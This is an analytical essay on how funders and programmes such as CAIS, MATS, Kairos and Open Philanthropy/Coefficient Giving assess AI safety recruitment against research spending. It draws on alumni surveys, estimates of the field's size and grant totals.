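The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took its model's inputs from surveys of people who ran programmes and from its own staff. It described the inputs as "first-pass guesses", most of them made after "a short moment of thought". Staff then adjusted them for consistency with each other. *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* sets out the definitions and values, so readers can change any they disagree with and rerun the published code.

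CAIS evaluated every programme as if it had not happened yet, without tracking what participants did, although it based some inputs, such as costs, on recent experience. It contacted Atlas's main organizers, but they were too busy to discuss the inputs. To compensate, it made optimistic assumptions about Atlas wherever it was very uncertain. For example, it gave fellows a much better chance than other students of doing research without a PhD. Even with these assumptions, Atlas came last. CAIS thanked Vollmer for feedback on the analysis, so he had probably seen its low estimate before he closed the programme four months later.

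CAIS also gave one of its own courses the second-lowest score, which is some evidence that it was not simply promoting its own work. When it substantially changed less disputed inputs, such as fixed costs and students' job prospects, most results changed by less than a factor of three. The exception was the student group, whose result depends heavily on how much a PhD student's work is worth compared with a scientist's.

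The estimates could be stable under these changes and still be inaccurate, because the relevance and discount weights matter more. The framework also gives no value to policy work, so a group that sent half its members into government would appear half as good as one that sent all of them into technical research. This puts groups such as Georgia Tech's, which taught policy as well as technical courses, at a disadvantage. Atlas is also at a disadvantage because its organizers wanted fellows to start ambitious projects of any kind.

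Readers asked for more detail. One asked which inputs were CAIS's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys, how CAIS had estimated ability, and whether it had changed its spending as a result. The thread contains no reply to these questions.

Another reader reported that every ability value in the published code was set to 1, and asked where the funded scientist's tenfold advantage came from. Nobody answered that either. The published figure of 84 QARYs requires a combined weight of about 100. Ability of 10 and relevance of 10 would produce that weight, as Oliver Z said, but so would average ability and relevance of 100. The second combination would change the meaning of the result, because it would involve an ordinary scientist on an exceptional topic.

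### Later estimates

CAIS invited people who disagreed to publish their own models. No later model appears to have replaced this one, and CAIS does not seem to have updated it with data on participants' actual careers. In April 2024 CEA linked to the analysis when it advertised for a co-founder of a new organisation to support AI safety groups, but it is unclear how much weight CEA gave the numbers.

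Some people measured programmes in research years without using the rest of CAIS's model. In an online discussion of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, one commenter started from 333 research years per $1 million. The commenter cut this to about 75 after learning about CAIS's 20% discount and assuming that half the new researchers would become scientists, and noted that a three-year delay before they started work would halve that.

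Even the number of participants a programme turned into researchers was uncertain. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp turned 5% to 10% of participants into safety researchers, but the share falls to 1.6% if the camp had no such effect on people who did not answer the survey. A better formula would not remove this uncertainty, which arises before any judgement about the researchers' ability or relevance.

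In September 2025, a commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* answered the claim that nobody had made such estimates by pointing to work Nuño Sempere had done in 2021. Sempere, a forecaster, also advised on the software behind CAIS's model.

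## From introductory programmes to research jobs

The Center for AI Safety had to guess how many students would become researchers, because student programmes seldom know where their members work a few years later. Programmes closer to the job market can track their alumni more easily. One, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), has published more about its alumni than most. It pairs each scholar with an experienced researcher for about three months of full-time work. Stanford students started it as a part-time project, according to 80,000 Hours, and its first programme ran in the winter of 2021–22.

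For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, which comes to at least $27,000 for 12 weeks. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 per student, so a funder needs a much higher success rate from MATS to get the same value for money.

### What 72 alumni reported

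In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied, which implies about 157 alumni. Fifty-six of the respondents (78%) were doing alignment research, 35 in jobs or internships and 21 independently.

The true share of alumni working in AI safety is between 36%, if none of the 85 people who did not reply were doing so, and 90%, if all of them were. It is more than half if at least 23 of the 85 were, which seems likely. Counting only jobs and internships, and not independent research, lowers the minimum to 22%. The distinction matters because independent researchers often live on short-term grants, sometimes from the same funders who pay for recruitment.

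The alumni described a wide range of work. One was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, one was co-founding a company, and another was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, which does not require peer review. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said the publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. The summary does not give separate figures for the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim.

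MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done instead of the programme. Twenty-four per cent named independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% named it with one, and 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% named independent alignment research of either kind. For them, MATS offered better or faster research rather than a new career.

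Thirty per cent of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after alumni said they would accept less, and the 2026 stipend still works out at about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week.

### The newer MATS figures

By the end of 2025, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers. It reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. According to a MATS notice on an academic mailing list, both percentages cover people who graduated before 2025. This restriction is sensible because recent graduates on a funded extension would otherwise count as successes while MATS was still paying them.

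MATS did not explain in the notices how it counted. In a reply to a reader of the 2024 survey, MATS staff had said they were looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% figure comes from that search, it is much better evidence than a survey that 54% of alumni did not answer.

If 80% of the first 157 alumni now work in the field, so do about 82% of those who did not reply to the survey in 2024, which would mean that non-response hardly distorted its results. That is surprising, but some may have found jobs after 2024, and "safety or security" may cover more than the survey's two alignment categories.

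A further survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper bound. Even that may be too generous, because its page on alumni outcomes gives conflicting figures. A table puts at least 83% of every cohort in AI safety organisations, while the text beneath it gives 50% to 80% or more. The most useful answers are about what respondents thought MATS had done for them. Thirty-two named better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger résumé helps a person get a job, but the field gains nothing if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

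Founders are a clearer gain, because they create jobs instead of competing for them. One respondent to the 2024 survey said Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, has said almost the same publicly. He had received a grant for AI safety research before he joined MATS, so the programme did not bring him into the field. But Apollo now employs about 19 people, and one such founder can add more to a programme's return than a dozen ordinary placements.

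### How scholars reached MATS

MATS appears not to have published how many of its scholars came through student groups or introductory courses, though it has treated both as sources of applicants. Kidd, its co-founder, wrote that the ideal applicant understands the field as well as someone who has completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, and MATS advertised its summer 2023 programme to AI safety student groups.

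Applicants in 2026 reported which courses and programmes they had taken, but a fault in the application form made the detailed answers unreliable. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, instead counts how many kinds of involvement each person ticked. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor wanted and one whom no mentor wanted, the wanted applicant had ticked more kinds 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

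Another question, which asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, better predicted which applicants mentors wanted. Mentors wanted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose rankings were closest to MATS's own, compared with 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings were furthest from it. An introductory course could well improve someone's answer, so courses may help in ways that don't show up in the count of programmes. But the question also rewards agreement with the organisation that set it, the kind of pressure Dave complained about at Columbia.

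Open Philanthropy's second career survey, in 2023, started with people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced them. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports answers from 329 of them. When listing their four main influences without prompting, 82 (25%) named a university group, while only six named MATS and five the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

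This does not show that groups are better value than MATS. At most 157 people had completed MATS by then, so the six respondents who named it are nearly 4% of its alumni. University groups would match that rate only if they had reached no more than about 2,100 people in their whole history, and Harvard and MIT alone enrolled 130 in one term. Six respondents also named the Atlas Fellowship, but some of them may have taught there. One person Bergal describes met a future colleague while teaching at Atlas and later joined 80,000 Hours' video team through her.

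Two of Bergal's other stories follow people from a campus group to a research job. Adam joined the Harvard AI Safety Team's reading group, met the head of Redwood Research at one of its retreats, did MATS at Redwood and stayed to work there. Gabe arrived at Harvard before it had a formal team, joined a weekly dining-hall discussion, attended a bootcamp and later ran the team before going to OpenAI. Bergal chose these people because she thought their work was valuable, so the stories illustrate how a group can lead to a job but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

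### Second fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay gathered the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye whether each job counted as AI safety work, and called the estimate a rough indication. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high.

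The dataset also leaves out people who do not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. It includes 218 MATS fellows, about half of those trained by the end of 2025. Someone who has left for an unrelated job has less reason to list a short AI safety programme, so the missing half probably did worse.

Clay was more troubled by the 72 people (11.1%) who went on to another fellowship. He had chosen these nine fellowships because he expected them to lead straight to jobs. A second fellowship costs a funder tens of thousands of dollars at MATS's prices and takes a place from someone who has not done one. But a reader pointed out that changing careers may take three months for some people and six for others.

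The differences between programmes fit the reader's explanation fairly well. Of the alumni of ERA, a Cambridge-based research fellowship, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% of MATS alumni, as one would expect if people use ERA as an earlier step. A shortage of jobs would also lead people to take second fellowships, but the share doing so should then rise each year as the number of fellows grows. Clay did not break the figure down by year, which would have been the obvious test.

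Other evidence of a shortage is stronger. One MATS alumnus wrote in 2024 that they had applied for years to any AI safety position that suited their circumstances. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, compared with 1,184 applications for its sixth programme, and made about 120 offers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. Yet 80,000 Hours also reports that employers struggle to fill senior posts, and that one institute received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship but only a few good ones for a job helping to run it. The shortage Zabel described in 2022 therefore persisted, and training more fellows would not fix it.

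Repeat fellowships also cause double counting if every programme claims its alumni's careers. At least 139 of Clay's 647 people had taken part in more than one programme, so the combined total would count at least one in five of them more than once.

### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimated total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year.

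McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. Critics said he had undercounted some groups and overcounted others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not ten, and that the list missed Chinese groups and many academics who do safety work without calling it that. An employee of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. McAleese agreed that he was really counting people at AI safety organisations.

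The alumni figures suggest that McAleese's count of the field is too low, that Clay's 80% is too high, or both. Eighty per cent of the 647 alumni in Clay's dataset is about 520 people, nearly half of McAleese's count. If the dataset covers half of all alumni and the rest have done equally well, nine fellowships account for almost everyone McAleese counted. That is implausible, because some people entered the field before any of the nine existed.

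The non-technical figure is less reliable. The organisations on McAleese's list that already existed in 2022 now have 294 non-technical staff, nearly triple the 100 counted three years earlier. Probably some of that increase is real growth and some is due to people the earlier count left out. His total also includes recruiters. MATS, Constellation, a London office for safety researchers and Harvard's student team account for 53 of the 604 technical staff, so his count of the field rises when funders hire recruiters, whether or not anyone they recruit does research.

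McAleese's list gives one headcount for each organisation, so his curve for earlier years depends on when organisations opened. Founding dates are therefore the list's best data for comparing the periods before, during and after the surge. The growth rates below use the number of organisations and subtract three that closed in 2024.

| Years | New technical organisations | Growth a year | New non-technical organisations | Growth a year |
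|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 5 | 13% | 9 | 24% |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 56% | 6 | 15% |
| 2023–2024 | 25 | 25% | 18 | 31% |

Technical organisations multiplied during the surge and then kept opening at about the same rate, while new non-technical organisations opened more slowly during the surge and multiplied after it. The list probably exaggerates the 2021 jump, because someone searching in 2025 will miss groups that opened in 2018 and soon closed.

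### Zabel's growth test

Zabel wanted signs by about March 2024 that the new spending was making the EA and longtermist community grow faster. AI safety did grow faster, at least on the technical side, but this only partly meets her test because the timing suggests the recruitment money contributed little.

Redwood Research, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center all opened in 2021. Rose had found that recruitment took two to four years, so few of the people who founded organisations in 2021 or 2022 could have been recruited by the surge. Most had entered the field earlier, and many drew on research grants, which grew over the same period. Recruits from 2021 and 2022 should have started to appear in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was also drawing people in. Governments responded to the same interest, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards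 and Innovation account for 135 of the 1,100 jobs.

The field grew by roughly 700 people between 2022 and 2025, and alumni counts give some idea of the programmes' share. By 2024, 105 more participants in BlueDot's 2022 course were in the field than when the course began. The MATS survey found 56 alumni in the field, some of whom BlueDot probably counted too. Both numbers are substantial relative to the field's growth. The 20 people whom BlueDot believed it had redirected are about 3% of that growth.

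For effective altruism, the test does not support Zabel. Todd estimated 7,400 active members in 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated his estimate in a way that would show faster growth. If the new money had raised annual membership growth from 14% to 20%, there would have been about 10,700 members after two years instead of 9,600. Detecting that difference would require a count accurate to within about 5%, and Todd's estimates were much rougher than that.

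Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes can't show whether the spending worked. Conference attendance depends on how many tickets and travel grants the organisers offer, so it can rise because the budget rose. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to recruitment, and the FTX scandal happened in the middle of Zabel's test period. An evaluator could fairly call the EA result inconclusive, but by Zabel's standard, seeing no sign of success counts against the spending.

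The two results are compatible if AI safety no longer needed EA as a source of people, as Georgia Tech's experience suggests. That could satisfy a funder who wanted to reduce risk from AI, but some of the surge money went to building a wider movement.

### Alumni at AI companies

One of the 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey was working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS first reported 7% but corrected it to 1.4% because some of the people it had counted fell outside the survey's scope. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied after data collection closed, and including them would raise the figure to 4.1%. MATS left them out because it had also excluded other late replies.

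The survey does not show how many alumni joined the companies that build the most advanced models, because alumni on safety teams there usually ticked "alignment". When a reader asked for the number, MATS said it would publish it separately. Clay estimated, again quickly, that about 30 people in his dataset, or 4.5%, worked at such companies outside their safety teams.

MATS had 56 alumni in alignment and three in capabilities, and Clay had about 520 people in the field and 30 at the companies, which gives ratios of roughly 19 and 17 to one. Applied to Habryka's worry, these ratios mean that a programme does net harm only if each person in capabilities work does at least 17 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

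Some people think that threshold is easy to pass, and others think it is absurdly high. Those who think it is too high argue that few people work on safety, so each addition matters more. If 20,000 people are making AI more powerful and 1,000 are making it safer, adding 17 people to the second group and one to the first enlarges safety by 1.7% and capabilities by 0.005%. But these percentages would understate the effect on capabilities if a person with safety training brought a company ideas that its other engineers lacked, as Habryka thought had happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

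The harder disagreement is over the safety teams at AI companies, which employ more of these people. McAleese lists 110 safety and governance staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, a tenth of the people he counts in the field. One MATS alumnus, about to join an Anthropic team that studies how models go wrong, hoped to inform safety policy there, gain engineering experience at the frontier and build up savings. Bergal would call that a success, since her survey included employees of AI companies among people doing valuable work, and one of the careers she presents leads to OpenAI. She accepts that recruitment can do harm but expects careful efforts to be very positive overall.

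Someone who believes that safety teams mainly make products easier to sell would count the same alumnus as a negative outcome. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good by speeding up AI progress, and suggests they support the particular work they approve of. That is reasonable advice for an individual, but it does not help an evaluator decide whether the alumnus is a positive or negative outcome.

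What each person would otherwise have done also matters. A fifth of MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. If one of them would have joined an AI company anyway, even a pessimist would count moving to its safety team as a gain. One reader of Clay's post pointed out that a fellowship might shift people in either direction, and nobody has measured which.

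Whether a funder counts alumni on company safety teams as a return also changes the cost of the research. The company pays the alumnus's salary, so a funder who counts that person gets decades of research for the cost of the training. Otherwise, the funder has paid to train the company's staff and got no return.

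## How funders weighed recruitment against research afterwards

Funders had to keep dividing their money while questions like these were unanswered. In August 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed the 45 people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of EA community building, and 41 replied. The guest list included Zabel, Berger, MacAskill, Habryka, Vollmer and Erwan, so many respondents had paid for or run the programmes of 2021 and 2022.

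### What the leaders said in 2023

On average, the leaders wanted 68% of the EA community's resources over the next five years to go to direct work, 23.5% to community and field-building, and 8% to research on which problems deserve priority. The standard deviation for field-building was 12 percentage points, so answers as far apart as 12% and 35% were not unusual. A few respondents wanted a ceiling of about 25% on meta work, while a couple wanted more for CEA, 80,000 Hours and student groups. Several were unsure whether campaigning on AI policy counted as direct work or recruitment. The averages are therefore rough, but the respondents mostly worked on recruitment, and their average share for it was still under a quarter.

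The leaders CEA surveyed thought 47% of all resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI, more than three times the share of any other cause, but CEA did not ask them to split recruitment money between AI safety and EA. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they averaged 5.4 both for having separate EA and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities and for doing most AI safety outreach without EA ideas. They were closer to neutral, at 4.5, on promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas.

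Respondents disagreed about which mistakes the movement was making. Three feared that EA was learning too little from FTX, and three that it was overreacting. One thought the movement was growing too much and another too little. Three thought its resources were shifting too far towards AI safety, and three that it relied too much on Open Philanthropy. The published list of worries does not include overspending on students, though one respondent doubted that AI safety had enough openings for the people broad outreach would bring in.

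These opinions were influenced by the main funder's. In a separate anonymous survey, 23 of the invitees rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to CEA.

### Moving the student groups

At the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy handed responsibility for funding EA student groups back to CEA, whose programme it had replaced in 2022. CEA had described the 2022 change as a tactical shift in funding source and "not a signal about impact". Rose gave a similar assurance about the 2024 change. As his team's portfolio grew, it wanted to pass its small-grant programmes to other organisations, and CEA knew the groups better because it already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them. He thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but could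 not be an excellent one.

Earlier in 2024, Open Philanthropy had announced that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would stop funding some smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy would also set a higher bar for grants that drew on the foundation's limited attention. Rose wrote that these changes were indirectly linked to his own decision, and that Good Ventures was not ending its funding for EA university groups.

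Open Philanthropy kept the AI safety groups until July 2025 because it had seen no clear candidate to take them over. It then chose Kairos, which it thought could support organizers more actively. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) had already described a project to provide AI safety groups with mentors and shared resources, which CEA would start and then spin off within about six months. Covarrubias later co-founded Kairos to run the project. The plan predates the handover by 19 months, which supports the administrative explanation, although it covered only non-monetary help.

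Kairos combined mentoring and funding in the Pathfinder Fellowship. It pairs people who run AI safety groups with experienced organizers and pays the groups' expenses, but it does not pay undergraduates for their time. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy and keep a similar bar for admission. Most organizers would get a payment card with a spending cap instead of a bank transfer, which simplifies their taxes. Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can apply for funding alone.

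Pathfinder and its predecessor grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100 by 2026. That year Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, or $25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organisers had cost about $2.3 million a year from 2022 to 2024. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Kairos now also runs the Global Challenges Project workshops and SPAR, a remote research mentorship programme that received 6,000 applications in its latest round, and is starting an incubator for new organisations. But a funder that had lost faith in student groups would be unlikely to give so much to the organisation that supports them. Kairos also plans to start more groups at top universities.

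Kairos had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for alumni, and staff then checked each one by hand. The count is probably reliable. The claim that Kairos caused a large fraction of these careers is weaker, because it relies on surveys before and after the programmes and on many alumni having had no contact with other programmes. If the new money produces another 80 such people, each will have cost $625,000. If it produces 800, each will have cost $62,500. Excluding people who would have entered the field anyway would raise both figures.

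### The evaluation behind the assurances

Rose based his assurance on data from earlier years and on "more recent impact evaluation work", which he said suggested that student groups were often very effective. He gave no reference for the newer work, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published it. It may be among the internal studies that Kidd described.

The nearest published substitute is the 2023 career survey that Bergal reported. Respondents named university groups as an influence most often, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%). Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

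Bergal's team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. The respondents included staff of field-building organisations, who are likely to have come through such programmes and think well of them. They also included promising people early in their careers, who had not yet done much of the work the grants were meant to produce. The survey therefore supports the claim that groups influence people whom the funder values, but, like the 2020 survey, it gives no cost per person to compare with a research grant.

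In his 2023 plan, Covarrubias called the existing models of field-building, including the Center for AI Safety's, "pretty simplistic". He suspected they left out the effects of student groups on people outside the groups, and he wanted a model that covered outreach to professors and graduate students. He thought one person could build it in less than two months, using less than a third of their time, but nobody appears to have published one.

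### What Coefficient Giving says it learned

Bergal is unusually well placed to compare recruitment with research, because in 2021 she spent half her time on technical AI safety grants and half on capacity building, Open Philanthropy's name for field-building. She moved to capacity building full time, partly because she thought that team was several times, perhaps ten times, more impactful. By 2026 she thought opportunities in technical research were much better than in 2021, but still considered capacity building "massively underrated". She wrote that she had no rigorous method for comparing the two.

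Her judgement in 2021 may have been right even if the average recruit was worth little, because a grantmaker compares the best projects available in each area. There may have been few good research projects left to fund at the time. This is a reason to expect recruitment's advantage to shrink as the field matures, which is roughly what Bergal reports.

She also asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He said that Redwood and MATS represented different ideas about how to increase the amount of safety research, and that it was very unclear which was better. He said MATS looked "at the very least competitive", and he thought the advice that people should not work on it early had turned out to be wrong. His praise for a training programme carries some weight because he runs a research organisation, although Coefficient Giving funds both Redwood and MATS.

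In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger drew the broader lesson that early bets compound. One of his examples was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. This small recruitment grant had a large return, but Berger chose it as an example after it had succeeded.

### What the grants show

Open Philanthropy's published grants do not allow a clean comparison of recruitment and research. The table combines statements by Open Philanthropy staff with *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count of the grants in its database.

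| Year | Capacity building | Technical AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $60 million | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | More than $65 million by 10 March | $62 million, without evaluations |
| 2023 | No comparable figure | $43 million, without evaluations |
| 2024 | No comparable figure | About $34 million, including $11 million without evaluations |
| 2025 | More than $150 million | More than $150 million |

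Zabel's figures for 2021 and 2022 cover all longtermist community building. The research figures for 2022 to 2024 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which sorted the grants mostly by name and acknowledges errors. "Evaluations" are tests of what AI systems can do, including dangerous things. The 2024 figures are projections from about the first ten months. The 2025 capacity-building figure comes from Bergal, and the 2025 research figure comes from MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising a fellowship with the research grantmakers.

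Excluding evaluations, research grants fell by 83% between 2022 and 2024. The analysis also concluded that most of the technical money went to "investment" rather than "direct" work, but it counted evaluations as investment along with field-building. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is research, so this conclusion is only weak evidence about recruitment.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave two reasons for the fall in research grants. His team had too few grantmakers and had found it hard to hire more, and when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Judging research grants takes technical experts, while generalists can assess a student group, so a shortage of experts would shift money towards recruitment even if research were the better investment.

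According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed a combined $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. If technical research received about $34 million in 2024, as the outside analyst counted, up to $134 million went to security and field-building. Recruitment may therefore have received several times as much as research that year, though the database may have lacked some research grants at the time of the count.

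By 2025 the recruitment and research budgets were about equal. The leaders who answered CEA's survey in 2023 would have given recruitment only about a quarter of the combined total, but they were dividing the resources of the whole movement, including its work on global poverty and animal welfare. AI companies pay for much safety research themselves and have little reason to pay for student groups, so a charitable funder can sensibly spend a larger share on recruitment in AI safety than in other causes.

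The balance may have moved towards research in 2026. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Kairos's $50 million recruitment grant is smaller than any of these. Coefficient Giving has not published separate 2026 totals for recruitment and research, so other recruitment grants could still make up the difference.

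The database's categories make a more exact comparison hard. In 2025 Open Philanthropy filed a $2.3 million grant for the ERA fellowships under capacity building, although the fellows do research. It filed a $461,000 grant under AI risk, although the grant included a fellowship in European technology policy. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which now holds much of the recruitment work, lists more than 250 grants worth over $400 million but gives no annual totals.

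Student groups were always a small part of the capacity-building budget. Open Philanthropy made four grants to 80,000 Hours between October 2023 and 2025, totaling about $16 million, more than twice what it spent on student organizers from 2022 to 2024. Two of those grants, worth $5.1 million, paid only for marketing.

### Whether short timelines favour experienced people

Bergal presented the usual argument for recruitment as a choice between spending time on direct work and spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. The friend's career is usually worth more, provided that persuasion works often enough and the career is long enough. The career's length depends on when powerful AI arrives.

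In an invented example, someone gives up a year of research to recruit. This raises the chance that each of ten equally able people enters the field by five percentage points, so the expected gain is half a researcher. The table shows how many years of research this half-researcher produces before transformative AI arrives, for two lengths of training after the recruiting year.

| Years until transformative AI | Two years of training | Seven months of training |
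|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The recruiter gives up one year of research. With five years left, recruitment breaks even if training takes two years and is clearly worthwhile if it takes seven months. With only three years left, it yields less research than the recruiter gave up in both cases. A better recruiter could reverse that result, but recruits could also be less able than the person who recruited them.

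The two training times are the midpoints of Kairos's old and new estimates. When Kairos started in 2024, its staff thought its best participants would need one to three years to start doing valuable work, so they considered moving away from young people. By 2026 they had cut the estimate to five to nine months and decided to expand their support for university groups. They attributed the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. Some participants had dropped out of university to work on AI safety, and others had left well-paid jobs to retrain.

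Kairos's revision is the most direct answer any organisation has given to the worry about timelines, but it applies only to the participants staff considered most promising, perhaps the top 30% in Pathfinder and the top 10% in SPAR. If staff judge promise partly by how quickly people act, the estimated delay will be too short. People who drop out start work sooner but lose training, which is a poor trade if powerful AI takes ten years to arrive. Rose had estimated a delay of two to four years in the earlier survey, but he counted from a person's first contact with EA, which often came well before any programme.

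The leaders had not thought the case for community building depended heavily on long timelines. In 2023, 29 of them rated how far it depended on a significant chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2040. The average was 3.24, a little below the middle if the scale ran from 1 to 7 like most of the others. Several said the answer depended on the kind of work. Recruiting experienced, credible people and building ways to coordinate in an emergency could both be valuable even with ten years left.

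In 2026, Coefficient Giving expressed support for both students and experienced people. Bergal wrote that university groups and workshops for young people were still "extremely neglected relative to their historic impact". The foundation's wider strategy emphasises founders. The foundation started Project Tailwind to find people who could lead ambitious new organisations, and thought many of them were working at the leading AI companies. Zabel now runs a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years.

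These priorities are compatible, because new organisations need both leaders and junior staff. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, who can run projects and organisations. It has since planned workshops for mid-career people. Bergal thought many people about to join established research and policy organisations would do more good by founding recruitment organisations or joining them early. Following that advice would take experienced people away from research now in the hope of more researchers later, which is less worthwhile if timelines are short.

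### Other funders, and spending fast again

Other funders have published less about students. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, paid out $6.67 million in 2023. As of August 2026, it was in a transitional period and had not published a payout report for a long time, according to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). The fund does not appear to have taken a recent public position on students or timelines. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists priorities such as limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, but not recruitment.

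By the bulletin's rough figures, which count some grants twice, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three quarters of the listed funders' money in 2025 and expected to supply a little over half in 2026. The change would come mainly from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy warned in 2024 that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had helped create the problem by discouraging his attempts to bring in other donors and declining to fund them. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for recent lost time and energy. He wrote that the number of funders had seemed to be growing when FTX arrived, and that he became fixated on the problem after FTX failed.

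In 2026 Coefficient Giving was again preparing for a large increase in funding, and its reasoning resembles Zabel's in 2022. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it expected a dollar now to be worth more than a dollar in two years. It lacked staff rather than money, so it shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

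The new money could also be unreliable, because the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends largely on the value of one company, as the FTX Future Fund's did. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that nobody knew how much new money would arrive, or when.
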